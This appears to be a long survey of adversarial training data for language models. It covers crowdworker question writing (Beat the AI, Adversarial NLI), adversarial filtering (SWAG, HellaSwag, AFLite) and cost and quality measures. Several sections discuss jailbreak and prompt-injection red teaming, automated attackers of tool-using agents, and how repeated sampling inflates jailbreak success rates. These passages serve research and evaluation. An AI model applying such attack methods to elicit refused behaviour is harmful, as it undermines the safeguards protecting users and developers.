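# Model-generated and human-written adversarial training data: cost and quality compared

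## What adversarial training data is and how its sources are compared

Adversarial training data consists of inputs that people or programs pick because a machine-learning model gets them wrong, and that developers then use to train a more robust model. An adversarial example is an input that a particular model (the *target model*) gets wrong but a competent person would get right. The second condition excludes inputs such as garbled questions with no answer, which also defeat a model but which nobody wants a model to learn from. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a web platform where people try to fool language models, and it applies this condition by having other people check the examples that succeed.

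Developers train on adversarial examples because a model can score well on ordinary test data by using shortcuts. SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), a standard benchmark of the late 2010s, gives a model a passage and a question whose answer is a stretch of that passage. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, checked 100 SQuAD questions by hand and found that for 57% of them the passage states the answer almost word for word, so a model can answer many questions by matching words. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had already shown that such models were fragile by using a program to insert distracting sentences into the passages. These sentences resembled the question but did not contradict the right answer, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).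 The average score of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36% F1, a measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Those models are long obsolete, but the case for adversarial training is the same today. If developers can find inputs on which a shortcut fails and train on them, the model can no longer do well by relying on that shortcut.

### From a first attempt to a training item

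For concreteness, take a passage from the interface that Bartolo and colleagues showed to their crowdworkers. It is about varmint hunting, the killing of animals that people regard as pests. Among other things it mentions that Louisiana has started a bounty program against the nutria, a non-native rodent, and that some former varmints, such as wolves, are now protected. The worker has to write a question, highlight the answer in the passage, and beat the model. (The passage and the rules come from the study; the questions and the model's replies below are illustrations.)

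The worker first asks, "Which US state has initiated a bounty program?" and highlights "Louisiana". The model also answers "Louisiana". A program computes the F1 score between the two answers, which here is 1, and any score above 0.4 counts as a win for the model. The threshold is deliberately low so that small differences in wording don't count as errors. For example, a reply of "New York City" where the worker highlighted "New York" scores 0.8.

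The worker tries again, this time avoiding the passage's wording, and asks, "Which animal may people no longer shoot as a pest?" The worker highlights "wolves" and the model returns "nutria". The answers don't overlap, so the question passes. If it is meant for the test set, three other people try to answer it, and at least one must match the worker's answer. Training questions get a lighter check, in which the researchers review a sample of each worker's output and discard all the work of anyone who falls below 80% acceptable. The passage, the question and the answer "wolves" then join about 10,000 other items, and the developers train a model on them.

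Every source of adversarial data goes through some version of these steps:

1. Propose an input.
2. Run the target model on it.
3. Check that the apparent failure is real.
4. Attach the right answer or, for a chat assistant, a good response or a reward.
5. Train, and preferably start again against the new model.

The order can vary. In the varmint example, the label comes with the proposal. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) let checkers overrule the writer's label. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

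The sources differ mostly in who or what produces the examples, and in how much that person or program learns from the target model's answers. In model-in-the-loop collection, people see the target model's answer immediately and keep writing until it errs. Adversarial filtering starts with machine-generated candidates and keeps those that a trained classifier cannot tell from the correct answer. Bartolo and colleagues rightly separate the two, because a filter can only select from what has already been written, while a person with live feedback can look for a weakness and then target it. Automatic edits change existing text by rule, as Jia and Liang did by inserting sentences. Generators write whole new questions or sentence pairs, and researchers call the result synthetic data whether or not people check it later.

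The remaining source is a language model that attacks another model. The target is usually a chat assistant or an agent that can use tools, and a failure is harmful or disobedient behavior rather than a wrong answer. Red teaming means deliberately provoking such behavior in order to find and fix it, and both people and machines do it. A jailbreak gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer.

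### Five measures

*Fooling rate* is the share of attempts on which the target model errs. In red teaming, it is usually called *attack success rate*. Either rate is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator and whether anyone checked the failures before counting them. In the first round of data collection by Nie and colleagues, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.68% of examples, but other people confirmed an error on only 18.33%.

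The gap between those two figures reflects *validity*, which means that the input makes sense, the label is right and the model's answer is actually bad. Dividing the lower rate by the higher shows that about 62% of the apparent failures in that first round were real. In the second round, against a stronger target, the rates were 16.59% and 8.07%, so only about half were real. The model's real errors probably became rarer while the writers kept making mistakes at closer to the old rate. If so, checking matters more as targets improve. Validity also depends on the rule for checking. *Beat the AI* required a match from only one of three people, which is an easier test to pass than the agreement between two verifiers that Nie and colleagues required.

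*Coverage* is the number of distinct kinds of failure that a source finds, and researchers have no settled way to count it. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes an automated attacker of tool-using agents, uses a grid that crosses 9 risk categories with 12 strategies. The attacker's first 500 successful attacks reached every category and every strategy. They reached more than 95 of the possible pairings in one type of attack but only somewhat more than 65 in the other. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) instead turns each attack into a vector and averages the similarity between pairs, with lower similarity meaning more variety. A grid misses any kind of failure that its designers left out. The similarity measure can overstate coverage, because two attacks with very different wording may exploit the same weakness.

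Coverage needs its own column because it can fall while success rises. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded an attacker only for success, and its attacks succeeded more often but became more alike. The experiment was small, with three runs and 26 target behaviors. The evidence on general-purpose attackers is more mixed. An untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers, but among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also had more varied attacks.

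*Robustness after training* is how well a model trained on the data withstands new attacks. Measuring it requires a control, because a good part of what looks like a model's weakness can be specific to one trained copy. Bartolo and colleagues took questions that had beaten BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, and retrained BERT on its original data, changing only the random seed. The original copy had scored 5.3 F1 on the test questions, and the retrained copy scored 29.4. BERT scored 47.9 after training on 10,000 adversarial questions and 27.3 after training on 10,000 ordinary ones, so the adversarial data improved the score by about 20 points. A comparison with the original copy would have put the gain at 43 points.

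*Cost per usable example* is total spending divided by the examples that survive the check, rather than by attempts.

### Success per attempt and success per goal

Attack success rates are also ambiguous because they can be measured per attempt or per goal. Suppose two attackers each get ten tries at each of ten goals. Attacker A has found a trick that works every time on four of the goals and never on the others. Attacker B succeeds once in ten tries on nine of the goals and never on the last. A succeeds on 40% of attempts and 40% of goals, while B succeeds on 9% of attempts and 90% of goals.

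| | Successful attempts | Success per attempt | Goals reached | Success per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 40 of 100 | 40% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Attacker B | 9 of 100 | 9% | 9 of 10 | 90% |

A is more than four times as good as B by one count and less than half as good by the other. Which count matters depends on the purpose. Someone defending a deployed system should worry about B, since a determined attacker only has to get through once. The choice is less clear for training data, because A produces more items but all 40 concern the same four goals.

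More attempts alone also raise the success rate per goal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1% and *K* is 392, that chance is 98%.

The figure 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported 89% success for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival on Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released that year. Their method drew 392 responses per goal and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the rival got a single response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined this result in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. In their rerun on the same 100 prompts, success on a single response stayed at around 20% across most of the settings that Huang and colleagues had varied, so most of the apparent advantage came from the number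 of tries. They also put harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each without a jailbreak, and succeeded on 83% of the goals. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues had a reported rate of 88%. The comparison is rough because the judges were not identical, but it suggests that a jailbreaking method should have to outperform plain repetition before anyone credits its design.

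### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of two sources fixes the target model, the goal, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the judge.

The target must be the same copy of the model, given how much changing the random seed affected BERT. The goals must also be the same, and they must be worth reaching. Chu and colleagues' test prompts included a request for tips on using dating apps, and their political category had ten prompts, of which Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where compliance would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Attackers also need the same access, whether to the target's weights, its probabilities, only its replies, or only a stand-in model to practise on. The judge can affect the result too. *RedTWIZ* (2025), an account of an automated attacker in a red-teaming tournament, reports that a software tool credited the attacker with successes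 against one defender for which human judges awarded no points. If an automated judge's errors affect two attackers unequally, they can even reverse the attackers' ranking.

The number of attempts is hard to standardize when comparing people with machines. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that an automated method often makes orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, at a very different cost per attempt. It also notes that open competitions mix experts with beginners and spammers, so the average entrant's results are a poor guide to what a skilled person can do. Giving both sides an equal number of attempts, such as 50, would remove the machine's main advantage. Equal budgets of money or time seem a better basis, preferably with success plotted against spending, but this requires putting a price on an expert's hour.

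Comparing two ways of collecting data from people is easier, and *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) does so with a clean design. The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either against a live model or with no model present. Both groups used the same pool of passages and got the same base pay, with a bonus for fooling the model. The researchers then matched the training sets so that each passage contributed the same number of questions to each set.

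### Data for training and data for testing

That experiment shows that adversarial data can be good for one purpose and not for another. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests than models trained on ordinary questions, but mostly did worse on a broad set of twelve other question-answering datasets. BERT scored significantly higher on nine of the twelve after training on ordinary questions. A random sample of everything the adversarial workers wrote also typically made better training data than only the questions that had fooled the model, although keeping only those questions is the natural way to build a hard test. These results are from 2021, on models that are tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a modern assistant, but the need to judge adversarial data separately for each purpose does.

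A large training set can also tolerate some labeling errors, but a mislabeled test item penalizes a model for answering correctly. Nie and colleagues built their test sets only from model errors that other people had confirmed. They also reserved some writers for testing so that a model could not score better by learning those writers' habits. Their training set of 162,865 examples includes unverified items that the model got right.

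Adversarial data can also remain useful for training after it has become too easy to be a good test. Bartolo and colleagues collected one set of questions written to fool BiDAF, an older and much weaker reading model. RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, could reach 73.2 F1 on that set, not far below the 78.5 of non-expert people, so the set had little remaining value as a test. But after training on it, RoBERTa scored 39.9 F1 on questions written to fool RoBERTa, compared with 22.1 after ordinary training and 41.0 after training on the same kind of questions as the test.

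Training only on adversarial questions lowered scores on ordinary ones. RoBERTa scored 72.1 on SQuAD after training on questions written to fool it, and 82.8 after training on the same number of SQuAD questions. Adding the full SQuAD training set to the adversarial questions removed the loss (86.5, against 86.3 for SQuAD alone). In the randomized experiment of Kaushik and colleagues, mixing in the original data narrowed the gap on the outside datasets but did not reliably close it.

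## What people produce when they write examples to fool a model

Much of the careful evidence about human adversarial writers comes from two language-understanding tasks, reading comprehension and natural language inference. The best-known datasets, from *Beat the AI* and *Adversarial NLI*, became the human-written standard for judging machine-generated ones such as SynQA (questions) and WANLI (inference pairs). Researchers then ran two controlled experiments to test whether trying to fool a model gives better training data than simply asking people to write examples. Their results seem to disagree, though less than at first glance.

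### What the writers saw and earned

In the inference task, Nie and colleagues gave each crowdworker a short passage and a target label. The label determined whether the worker had to write a sentence that was definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither. After each attempt, the worker saw the probability the model assigned to each label and could tell how close the attempt had come to fooling it. Workers had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. When they succeeded, they also explained why they thought the model had failed.

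One passage, for example, describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which follows from the passage. The model classified the sentence as neither following from the passage nor contradicting it, and the worker guessed that the word "believed" had made the sentence look uncertain.

Payment rules matter because writing a bad question is often the easiest way to make a model "fail". Nie and colleagues paid their bonus only after other people had confirmed the error. Bartolo and colleagues paid $2 for a task of up to five questions that beat the model. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.75 for five questions plus $0.15 for each one that fooled the model, so a worker could double the fee, and the bonus depended only on the model's answer. To limit abuse, they had other workers check about a fifth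 of the questions and discarded all the work of any writer with at least 20% invalid questions.

### Fooling rates as the target improves

For both datasets, people wrote examples to fool a series of increasingly strong models. The inference rounds started with BERT and moved to RoBERTa, which the researchers retrained on data from earlier rounds. The reading-comprehension study ran three separate collections, and none of its target models was trained on data from the other collections.

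| Task and target | Training examples | Model erred | Error confirmed | Average time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, round 1 (BERT) | 16,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 199 s |
| Inference, round 2 (RoBERTa) | 45,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 355 s |
| Inference, round 3 (RoBERTa, more data) | 100,459 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 284 s |
| Reading (BiDAF) | 10,000 | 59.4% | about 52% | at least 110 s |
| Reading (BERT) | 10,000 | 47.1% | about 40% | at least 144 s |
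| Reading (RoBERTa) | 10,000 | 44.0% | about 36% | at least 137 s |

The inference times are per verified example. The confirmed rates for reading comprehension are estimates, calculated by multiplying the raw fooling rate by the share of validation and test questions that at least one of three other people could answer (88%, 85% and 83%). The reading comprehension times are the average task time divided by five, which is a minimum because some workers may have written fewer than five questions.

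The gap between the two tasks probably comes mostly from the tasks and how errors were confirmed, not from the writers. An inference model picks one of three labels and can be right by luck, while a reading model has to find the right stretch of text. The reading study also used a looser rule for confirming an error.

Within each task, a stronger model was harder to fool. In the inference task, the average number of tries rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the second. The error rate then rose slightly in the third round, but that round added news, fiction, speeches and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages. On Wikipedia alone, the confirmed error rate fell to 6.9%.

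Writers also changed what they wrote from round to round. An expert linguist labeled 500 examples from each inference round and found that 38% of the first round's examples relied on numbers, often dates and ages. The share was 32% in the second round and lower in the third, although the paper gives both 10% and 17% for that round. The share that relied on outside facts rose from 53% to 63%. This is roughly what one would hope for, since writers have to find a new weakness once the model has learned to handle an old one.

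Questions that were harder for models were also harder for people. In the reading study, the F1 score of a randomly chosen human checker fell from 78.5 on questions written against BiDAF to 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa. Some of the questions the checkers failed were presumably valid but difficult, and the researchers removed these from the test sets along with the broken ones.

The writers might find only the quirks of a single trained copy of a model. To guard against this in the later rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa with different random seeds and picked one at random for each turn. These models still scored about 20% on the resulting tests, below the 33% that guessing would give, so the writers must have found weaknesses that the copies shared.

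### What models learned from the data

Training on the adversarial inference data greatly improved accuracy on adversarial tests. RoBERTa trained on two ordinary datasets, SNLI and MNLI, scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the tests from the three rounds. Adding the adversarial data and a fact-checking dataset raised these scores to 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%, while accuracy on ordinary tests stayed about the same.

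The extra volume of data doesn't explain the gains from adversarial examples. When Nie and colleagues replaced some of the ordinary examples with an equal number of adversarial ones, accuracy on the first round's development set rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, and accuracy on the later rounds rose by about 15 points. Confirmed model errors were also much more useful for training than unverified examples, which left the model at chance in the later rounds.

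However, most of the improvement on rounds two and three could come from learning how workers tend to phrase a contradiction, for example, rather than from better reading. A version of RoBERTa that was given only the worker's sentence, without the passage, should have been reduced to guessing, but it scored 46.3% and 42.8% on those rounds, within three points of the full model. A sentence-only model trained on ordinary data scored at or below chance on the same tests.

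Nie and colleagues instead attribute the result to the difficulty of the tests. They point out that RoBERTa trained only on their data scores about 86% on MNLI, which it couldn't do if it had learned only tricks of phrasing. This is a good argument that the data is useful for training, but it doesn't show that the gains on those particular tests came from better inference.

Results on tests from other researchers are more reassuring. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a stress test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, which fits with how often writers in the first two rounds had used numbers.

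In reading comprehension, combining questions written to fool different models worked well. RoBERTa trained on SQuAD alone scored 26.7 F1 on the questions written to fool RoBERTa. Adding all three adversarial sets, now called AdversarialQA, to the training data raised this to 52.7 without lowering the SQuAD score.

The strength of the target model affected how well training carried over to other datasets. Bartolo and colleagues tested RoBERTa on NaturalQuestions, a dataset collected without a target model. RoBERTa scored 62.8 F1 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. It scored 66.9 after training on the same number of questions written to fool BiDAF, a weaker model, but only 61.6 when the questions were written to fool RoBERTa. Questions that beat a strong model may be too unusual to teach it much about ordinary ones.

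### The randomized comparison

None of this shows that the adversarial setting itself was responsible, because the datasets also differ in their writers, passages and instructions. The randomized experiment by Kaushik and colleagues removes that problem. They recruited 741 writers and divided them into three groups. One group worked against BERT, one against a newer model called ELECTRA, and one without a model. Each group wrote five questions on each of 10,000 passages. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

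The benefit on other adversarial tests could be large. On the questions that Bartolo and colleagues had collected against RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model matched the correct answer exactly 21.9% of the time after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But ELECTRA got no such benefit from training on questions written to fool it.

On six of the twelve outside datasets, BERT scored more than 10 points lower after training on adversarial questions than after training on ordinary ones. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, separate two possible causes. BERT matched 28.6% of answers after training on ordinary questions, 24.7% after training on a random sample of what the adversarial writers produced, and 16.1% after training on only the questions that had fooled the model. So about 4 points of the loss came from asking people to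 write adversarially, and almost 9 came from discarding the questions that didn't fool the model. RoBERTa's scores fell in the same order.

The mix of questions suggests why. In development sets of about 1,130 questions each, 148 questions from ordinary writers began with "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial sample and 50 in the set of questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so the writers learned to avoid them, and keeping only the questions that fooled it removed many of the rest. A model trained on that set sees too few easy date questions, which are common elsewhere.

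### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that earlier projects had stopped too soon. Writers facing a model that keeps improving should eventually have to cover most of what makes a task hard, but one to three rounds may be too few. Running the process for years was impractical, so the researchers made the task smaller. They ran 20 rounds with only ten passages and asked only whether a sentence followed from the passage.

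The researchers compared three ways of collecting data: with no model, with a fixed model, and with a model they retrained after every round. Each method collected 550 sentences per round. At least three people then labeled each sentence without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept a sentence only if all three agreed or, after a disagreement, four out of five did. This left about 7,000 sentences per method.

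The main test was a set of about 1,000 examples on the same ten passages. Eight researchers, three of whom co-wrote the study, created the examples without a target model.

Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but its benefit then leveled off. By round 20, the model trained on data from the updated-model group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The former reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. The fixed-model data also significantly outperformed the ordinary data, but by a smaller margin. When the researchers trained ALBERT, which had played no part in the collection, the updated-model data gave 85.8% accuracy and about 16% fewer errors than ordinary data, which gave 83.1% accuracy. Some of the original advantage was therefore specific to RoBERTa.

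The adversarial sentences cost about twice as much each because people took longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, since a small adversarial set outperformed a large ordinary one. The sentences were also longer, more varied and less revealing of the label. A model given only the sentence could predict the label 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary data.

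### Why the two experiments differ

Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of rounds. Their results support this, since they too would have found ordinary data better if they had stopped after four rounds. But the number of examples per passage changed along with the number of rounds. Wallace and colleagues ended with almost 700 training examples per passage, while the BERT training sets of Kaushik and colleagues had about three. A model that sees only three odd questions about a passage has little chance to learn what connects them. The success of the fixed-model group also suggests that updating the target model is only part of the explanation.

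Wallace and colleagues also selected training examples differently, keeping every sentence that passed the label check, whether or not it had fooled the model. They therefore avoided keeping only the examples that fooled the model, the step that did the most damage in the TriviaQA results. They also continued training a model already trained on three large inference datasets, whereas the main comparison in the randomized study used models trained only on the new questions.

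The headline results come from different kinds of tests. The 26% reduction is for new sentences about familiar passages. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside inference datasets, all three collection methods gave about the same accuracy as the starting model. The randomized study found a loss on unfamiliar data, so neither experiment found a general benefit there. Together, the studies support adversarial writing when developers can afford many examples in a narrow area they care about, but give little support to a single round spread thinly over a broad area.

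### Fooling newer models

These fooling rates were measured on models from 2020 or earlier and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The examples themselves, however, were still difficult for later models. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that even the largest models it tested did not exceed 70% on Adversarial NLI, five years after the benchmark's release. Disputed labels may account for some of the remaining errors on such benchmarks. On MNLI, scoring models against the majority view of many annotators instead of the original label raised average accuracy by more than five points.

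More recent projects have tended to change the writers or the material. In an early example, *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) showed trivia enthusiasts explanations of the model's predictions, then tested the questions they wrote in live matches between people and computers. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) describes a successor in which five expert writers produced 399 questions for prizes of $100 to $500. People still outperformed the models on these questions.

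*LongBench v2* (2024) used much longer texts, asking for questions about documents of 8,000 to 2 million words. It rejected a question if three models all answered it correctly, or if a human reviewer could do so within three minutes. Its guidelines also discouraged questions that require counting more than ten things, because most models do badly on them. That rule addresses the problem in the randomized study, where writers drifted toward whatever the model did badly on.

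*ELAIPBench* (2025) has specialists write questions about full AI research papers. A writer has to revise each question until three language models all get it wrong, and separate teams then verify the evidence and the answer. One of the three models was GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then, so a question that fools all three may not fool the best systems of 2025.

Ordinary people still take part in adversarial studies. Crowdworkers have attacked chat assistants to get harmful replies rather than wrong answers. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models reworded statements to fool a lie detector, and 349 lay raters judged whether the rewordings fitted the original accounts. But the detector was a model trained for one narrow classification task, so the study doesn't show whether a crowdworker with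 a short passage and ten tries could still fool a leading model of 2026. The move to experts and long documents suggests that dataset builders no longer count on this.

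## Adversarial filtering: SWAG, HellaSwag and AFLite

Adversarial filtering takes its wrong answers from a language model instead of crowdworkers, whose phrasing habits revealed many labels in Adversarial NLI. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *SWAG* to build a multiple-choice test of common sense. Each question gives a video caption and the first words of the next caption, followed by four possible endings. The right answer is normally the real ending, and a language model wrote the other three.

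### How the loop works

With SWAG's settings, the procedure is:

1. A language model writes 1,023 endings for each context, and the program assigns nine of them to the question.
2. The program splits the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% held out.
3. A classifier trains on the 80% to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In each held-out question, the program looks for machine-written endings that the classifier scores below the real one. It replaces two of them with unused endings that score higher.
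5. The program makes a new random split, trains the classifier again, and repeats until accuracy levels off.

As an illustration, suppose there are 100 questions, each with one real ending and three machine-written ones. The classifier trains on 80 questions, then picks the ending it scores as most likely to be real in each of the other 20. It gets 12 right, or 60%. One of those 12 begins "A man lifts a kettle off the stove. He".

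| Ending | Score | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| pours the water into a cup (real) | 0.60 | keeps it |
| pours the stove into a cup | 0.10 | replaces it with an ending that scores 0.65 |
| sits down on the steam | 0.20 | replaces it with an ending that scores 0.75 |
| puts the kettle in his ear | 0.55 | keeps it |

The classifier would now pick the ending that scores 0.75 and get the question wrong. If the same happens with 8 of the 12 questions, accuracy on these 20 falls to 20%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. That drop exaggerates the progress, because the program picked the replacements to beat this particular classifier. In the next round, a new classifier trains on a different 80 questions, including many that already have replacements, and may learn to spot the new endings too. It might get 11 of the other 20 right, the next classifier 10, and so on. In SWAG,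 classifier accuracy started at about 60% and ended close to chance after more than 100 rounds.

This loop doesn't check that endings labeled wrong are actually wrong. A machine-written ending that describes a reasonable next event is also hard to detect, so the loop tends to keep it. People therefore have to check the result.

### SWAG and BERT

The generator in SWAG was an LSTM, a type of neural network that was standard before transformers. SWAG's filter combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length and word choice.

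Crowdworkers then saw each real ending next to five machine-written ones that had survived the filter. They picked the best two and rated all six as likely, unlikely or gibberish. They put the real ending in the top two 73.7% of the time. They rated a third of the machine-written endings as likely and 9.1% as gibberish, which suggests how many bad questions the loop would have produced without human checks. After the first 1,000 questions, only one worker checked each item. The final dataset had about 113,000 questions and cost $23,000, or about 20 cents per question.

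The best model at release scored 59.2%, compared with 88% for five crowdworkers voting together on a sample of 100 questions. BERT came out two months later, in October 2018, and scored over 86%.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that BERT had mostly learned to recognize machine-written text in SWAG. BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG's validation set, and still scored 74.8% when the researchers trained and tested it on the endings alone. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, higher than the best earlier model's score on the full question.

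Fixing this required a better generator as well as a better filter. When the researchers reran the loop on endings from SWAG's LSTM with BERT-Large as the classifier, accuracy never fell below roughly 75%. The filter can only select from the generated endings, and BERT could detect almost all of the LSTM's. With endings from GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, accuracy fell below 30%.

### A stronger generator and filter: HellaSwag

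HellaSwag used GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the filter. Of its 70,000 questions, 25,000 are based on video captions and 45,000 on how-to articles from WikiHow. Each ending in the WikiHow questions is two sentences long.

The human check had more to fix this time, at least on the captions. Before checking, people answered only 60% of the caption questions correctly, presumably because GPT had written many endings that made sense. The researchers had workers rate the endings over several rounds, replaced those that seemed realistic, and kept the questions with the highest agreement. This raised human accuracy to 94%. BERT's accuracy on the captions also rose, from 25.5% before checking to 51.7% on the final test, so the check probably undid some of the filtering.

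When HellaSwag was released, people scored 95.6% overall and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. The other models scored lower, even though the filter had targeted BERT. For example, the model that had led on SWAG with 59.2% scored 33.3% on HellaSwag.

However, the difficulty depended heavily on the strength of the filter. Zellers and colleagues rebuilt the WikiHow part with BERT-Base as the filter instead of BERT-Large, which has about three times as many parameters. BERT-Large then scored 63%, up from about 41% on the original. They expected later models to eventually solve HellaSwag, possibly by picking up on spurious patterns, and proposed rebuilding the dataset with newer models whenever that happened.

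### People writing in the same format: CODAH

For *CODAH*, Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues (2019) had people write questions in SWAG's format. The writers wrote the context and all four endings for each question, and immediately saw how a BERT-Base model trained on SWAG answered it. Most of them were computer science students who knew how such models worked.

The students earned extra course credit for each valid question that fooled this model, and the same amount again if the question fooled a model trained on the other submissions. The second reward is clever because a trick that many students use no longer earns it once a model can learn the trick.

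The researchers read all 4,149 submissions and kept 2,801, about two-thirds. BERT-Large scored 67.5% on these after training on the rest of the dataset, and people scored 95.3%. Questions involving numbers were especially hard for BERT, which scored 58.2% on them even with SWAG as additional training data, while people scored 97.6%.

Most of the apparent difference in difficulty between CODAH and SWAG comes from the amount of training data. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on only 2,241 SWAG questions, to match the size of CODAH's training sets, it scored 75.2% on SWAG, about 8 points higher than on CODAH's human-written questions. For GPT, the gap was only 1.3 points (63.6% on SWAG and 62.3% on CODAH). Much of CODAH's extra difficulty may have been specific to BERT, the model that the students were trying to fool.

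CODAH was also partly solvable without the context. BERT scored 52.2% from the endings alone, roughly what it would get by ruling out two of the four endings and guessing between the others. Chen and colleagues argue that this can be a legitimate use of common sense. In one of their wrong endings, a man phones his mother to say he doesn't have his phone, which a reader can reject without the context.

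### HellaSwag since its release

Models have nearly caught up with people on HellaSwag. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) audited the dataset, and its results imply a score of about 92% for Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba. That is less than four points below the human score reported at HellaSwag's release, and far stronger models have appeared since. Developers still report HellaSwag scores for open models such as OLMo 3 and Gemma 3, but the test now does little to distinguish strong models from one another.

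The audit used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check all 10,042 validation questions for problems. On a sample that people also annotated, the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Grammar errors or typos in at least one wrong ending | 68.6% |
| Grammar errors or typos in the correct ending | 24.1% |
| Wrong endings with utterly implausible wording | 85.1% |
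| More than one correct ending | 8.0% |
| A wrong ending that is better than the labeled answer | 1.1% |

The first two rows point to a generator artifact, because people wrote the correct endings and a 2018 model wrote the wrong ones. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, averaged 62%. It scored 65% when the wrong endings contained errors and 54% when the correct ending contained errors.

The 85.1% figure is less surprising given that HellaSwag's creators wanted wrong endings that people would find ridiculous. They bet that models couldn't recognize the nonsense, which was true of BERT but isn't true of better models. The disagreement with Chen and colleagues is over whether recognizing it should count toward a model's score. Chizhov and colleagues argue that a wrong ending should be wrong only because of the context, since otherwise a model can succeed by picking the most natural text. This seems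 right for a test meant to measure reasoning about what happens next, even if spotting absurdity is also a useful ability.

They also deleted the context altogether and found that, on average, 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. That figure includes questions that a model got wrong both times, so accuracy is easier to interpret. Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy fell from about 92% to about 70% without the context, so the context matters for a substantial minority of questions. But 70% is still very high, since guessing among four options would get about 25% right. Ten models, most of them small, all answered the same 18% of questions correctly without the context, which would almost never happen by chance.

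Contamination, meaning that models saw the test during training, probably isn't the main explanation. Models often gave the same wrong answer with and without the context, which memorizing the answers would not explain.

### AFLite: deleting items instead of replacing endings

Text written entirely by people has no generator artifacts. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) takes existing human-written items and deletes the easy ones. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to build a large set of problems about what a word refers to. In the classic example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes what "it" refers to from the trophy to the suitcase, and the two versions are called twins.

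Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 such questions, mostly easy for people, and other workers judged 68% of them valid. The researchers used 6,000 of the valid questions to train RoBERTa for the task and then discarded them. They ran the remaining 47,000 through this model to convert each into a list of numbers (an *embedding*). AFLite then repeats the following round:

1. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, to predict the answer from the embedding.
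2. Have each classifier predict the answers to the questions it didn't train on.
3. Give each question a score, which is the share of these predictions that are correct.
4. Delete up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, provided they score at least 0.75.

In the first round, each question gets about 50 predictions. A question with 40 correct predictions scores 0.8 and may be deleted, while one with 26 scores 0.52, close to chance on a two-way choice, and stays. The process ends when there are fewer than 500 questions to delete in a round. AFLite takes much less compute than running SWAG's loop with a large model as the filter, because the embeddings stay fixed and only the small classifiers need retraining.

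This left 12,282 of the questions workers had written, about one in six. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the resulting test and people scored 94.0%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2%. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a score of 87.5% for GPT-4, given only a few examples beforehand.

| Dataset | Who wrote the wrong answers | Filter or live opponent | Questions | Model at release | People |
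|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | LSTM | Four small style models | 113,000 | 59.2% | 88% |
| HellaSwag | GPT | BERT-Large | 70,000 | 47.3% | 95.6% |
| CODAH | Mostly students | BERT-Base, live | 2,801 | 67.5% | 95.3% |
| WinoGrande | Crowdworkers | Linear classifiers on RoBERTa embeddings | 12,282 | 79.1% | 94.0% |

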